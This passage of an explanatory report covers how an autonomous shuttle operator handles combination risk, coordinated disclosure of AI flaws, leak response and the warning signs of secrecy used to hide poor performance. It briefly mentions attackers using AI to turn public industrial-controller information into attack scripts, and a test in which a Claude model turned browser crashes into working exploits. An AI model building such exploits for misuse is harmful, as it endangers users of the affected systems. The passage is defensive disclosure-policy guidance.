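Separate releases can together reveal a restricted fact, so the company needs a register of what it has already released and what the supplier, the council and other operators have published about the same model. Before a technical release, someone should spend an hour trying to work out a restricted fact from the register and the new item. Attackers have already used AI to turn public information about industrial controllers into attack scripts, so it makes sense for the reviewer to use an approved AI tool for this check.

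This argument is easy to abuse, because almost any fact could be part of some combination. A reviewer who wants to block a release on these grounds should have to name the other items in the combination and say what they would reveal together. If the other item is the hedge-cutting tender, rewording the tender may be better than withholding a safety notice.

### Disclosing faults in step with the fix

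Security researchers distinguish two ways of revealing a flaw. In full disclosure, the finder tells everyone everything at once. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells whoever can fix the flaw, then publishes after a delay. According to Hall and colleagues, researchers widely regard coordinated disclosure as best practice, though they still argue about how long the delay should be.

Coordinated disclosure began with software vulnerabilities, which attackers exploit, but a driving model can fail dangerously with no attacker involved. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) extends the practice to flaws, which it defines as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of a model's design, where the scope includes the model's known limitations. This gives operators another reason to publish those limitations, since a cyclist who doesn't know what a shuttle is supposed to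 handle can't tell whether she has seen a flaw. The definition excludes behaviour vulnerabilities, because a shuttle that stops for a man trapping its passengers is doing what its designers intended. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines flaws more broadly, as any conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a safety or security policy, even an unwritten one. That definition could include the shuttle case.

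Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that people often do not know where to report, and that recipients rarely pass reports on to others with the same problem. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, yet most had a field for the model's name but none for its version or how the person was using it, which developers also need to know. Their system, FLARE-AI, lets a reporter send one report to several organisations. It is mainly for general-purpose models, but the shuttle company could copy the idea with a short form that has fields for the shuttle's number, the time, the place and what happened, and an optional field for the reporter's name.

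Sharing reports matters because different operators use the same suppliers. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, observed that someone who finds a problem in one system isn't checking whether other vendors have the same weakness. The university's CERT Coordination Center can review a report and arrange disclosure with every affected company. A wheelchair user in one town cannot know that the next town's buses run the same model, but the supplier knows which operators use it.

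For the dusk fault, the order might be:

| When | Who hears | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | Remote assistants, supplier, regulator, other operators | The fault, the conditions as far as the engineer knows them, and the decision to stop at dusk |
| Next morning | Wheelchair users and the public | The shuttles may not detect a wheelchair at dusk, and the service has stopped at that time |
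| Every week | Regulator and other operators | Progress on the fix, and any new conditions |
| After every fleet has the fix | Everyone | What went wrong, how the supplier fixed it, and how it tested the fix |

The only reason to delay the public warning overnight is to let other towns stop their own vehicles first. If a town refuses to stop its vehicles, the warning should go out anyway.

The technical account can't be released until every fleet has installed the fix, because a fix can reveal the fault it repairs. Bagnall notes that language models make it easier to build an attack from a software patch, so it is more important that everyone installs the patch at the same time. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 181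 of 250 trials. Anthropic ran the test itself, with some of the browser's defences removed, and nobody has independently repeated it. Someone with both the old and the new driving models might similarly be able to compare them and see which scenes the supplier had worked on.

A deadline still helps, because without one the supplier can take as long as it likes. Software researchers often allow 90 days. A driving model may need longer, and the company can agree to an extension if the shuttles stay off the road at dusk and the supplier shows progress. The company should also have the public notice ready from the first day, since somebody else may find the fault and post it. The order to stop at dusk reduces the danger, and the Linux kernel documentation recommends sharing such measures because they can protect users until they install the fix.

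### After a leak

Suppose a supplier's engineer mistakenly posts a configuration file containing the sensor-disagreement threshold on a public website, and nobody notices for nine days. The company may never find out who read the file, so it should assume that an adversary did.

The company should first make the knowledge less dangerous, and the quickest way is to tighten the operating limits. With a half-second reaction and the braking assumed earlier, cutting the shuttles' speed from 30 km/h to 15 km/h reduces the stopping distance from about 11 metres to just under 4. The company could also suspend service on the streets where someone could most easily interfere with a sensor unseen. It can do both that afternoon, while a new threshold will take about a month to test. It should not install an untested threshold overnight, because one that is too strict would make shuttles stop all over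 town.

The company can then deal with this leak by changing the number, but it should also ask why one number mattered so much and whether a second check would make the next leak less serious. If it cannot change the leaked item, as with the dusk fault, it has to keep the tighter limits until the supplier has fixed the model.

The company also has to tell remote assistants what interference might look like on their screens, and warn other operators with the same software as soon as it has confirmed the leak. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) summarises the UK Government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* as asking operators to give users accessible guidance on limitations and failure modes, and to support them during and after a security incident. The company can tell passengers that the shuttles are running slowly because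 of a security problem without repeating the number.

It is worth emailing the website to ask it to delete the file, but the other steps should not wait for a reply, because copies may survive after the original is gone, as they did with the traffic-cone video. Different people should handle the search for whoever leaked the file, partly because it is slower and partly because a leak can turn out to be a technician's protected disclosure about a danger her managers had ignored.

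### Signs that secrecy is hiding poor performance

A company can follow every step above and still use it to bury bad news. Any of these signs might have an innocent explanation, but two or three together should worry a regulator or a board member:

- The company publishes an average and restricts the breakdown, which could hide a poor result for wheelchair users.
- Good results from a test appear in a press release, while bad results from the same test are "security sensitive".
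- Nobody can name an action that an attacker would take with the information.
- The restriction began just after an accident or a failed test.
- The reason changes when someone challenges it, for example from security to trade secrets.
- The regulator or the company's own technicians cannot see the item either.
- Secrecy is supposed to buy time for a fix, but no engineer is working on one.
- Review dates pass and the same manager, whose bonus depends on the service running, renews the restriction each time.
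- The company knows about a serious fault and has not changed its operating limits.
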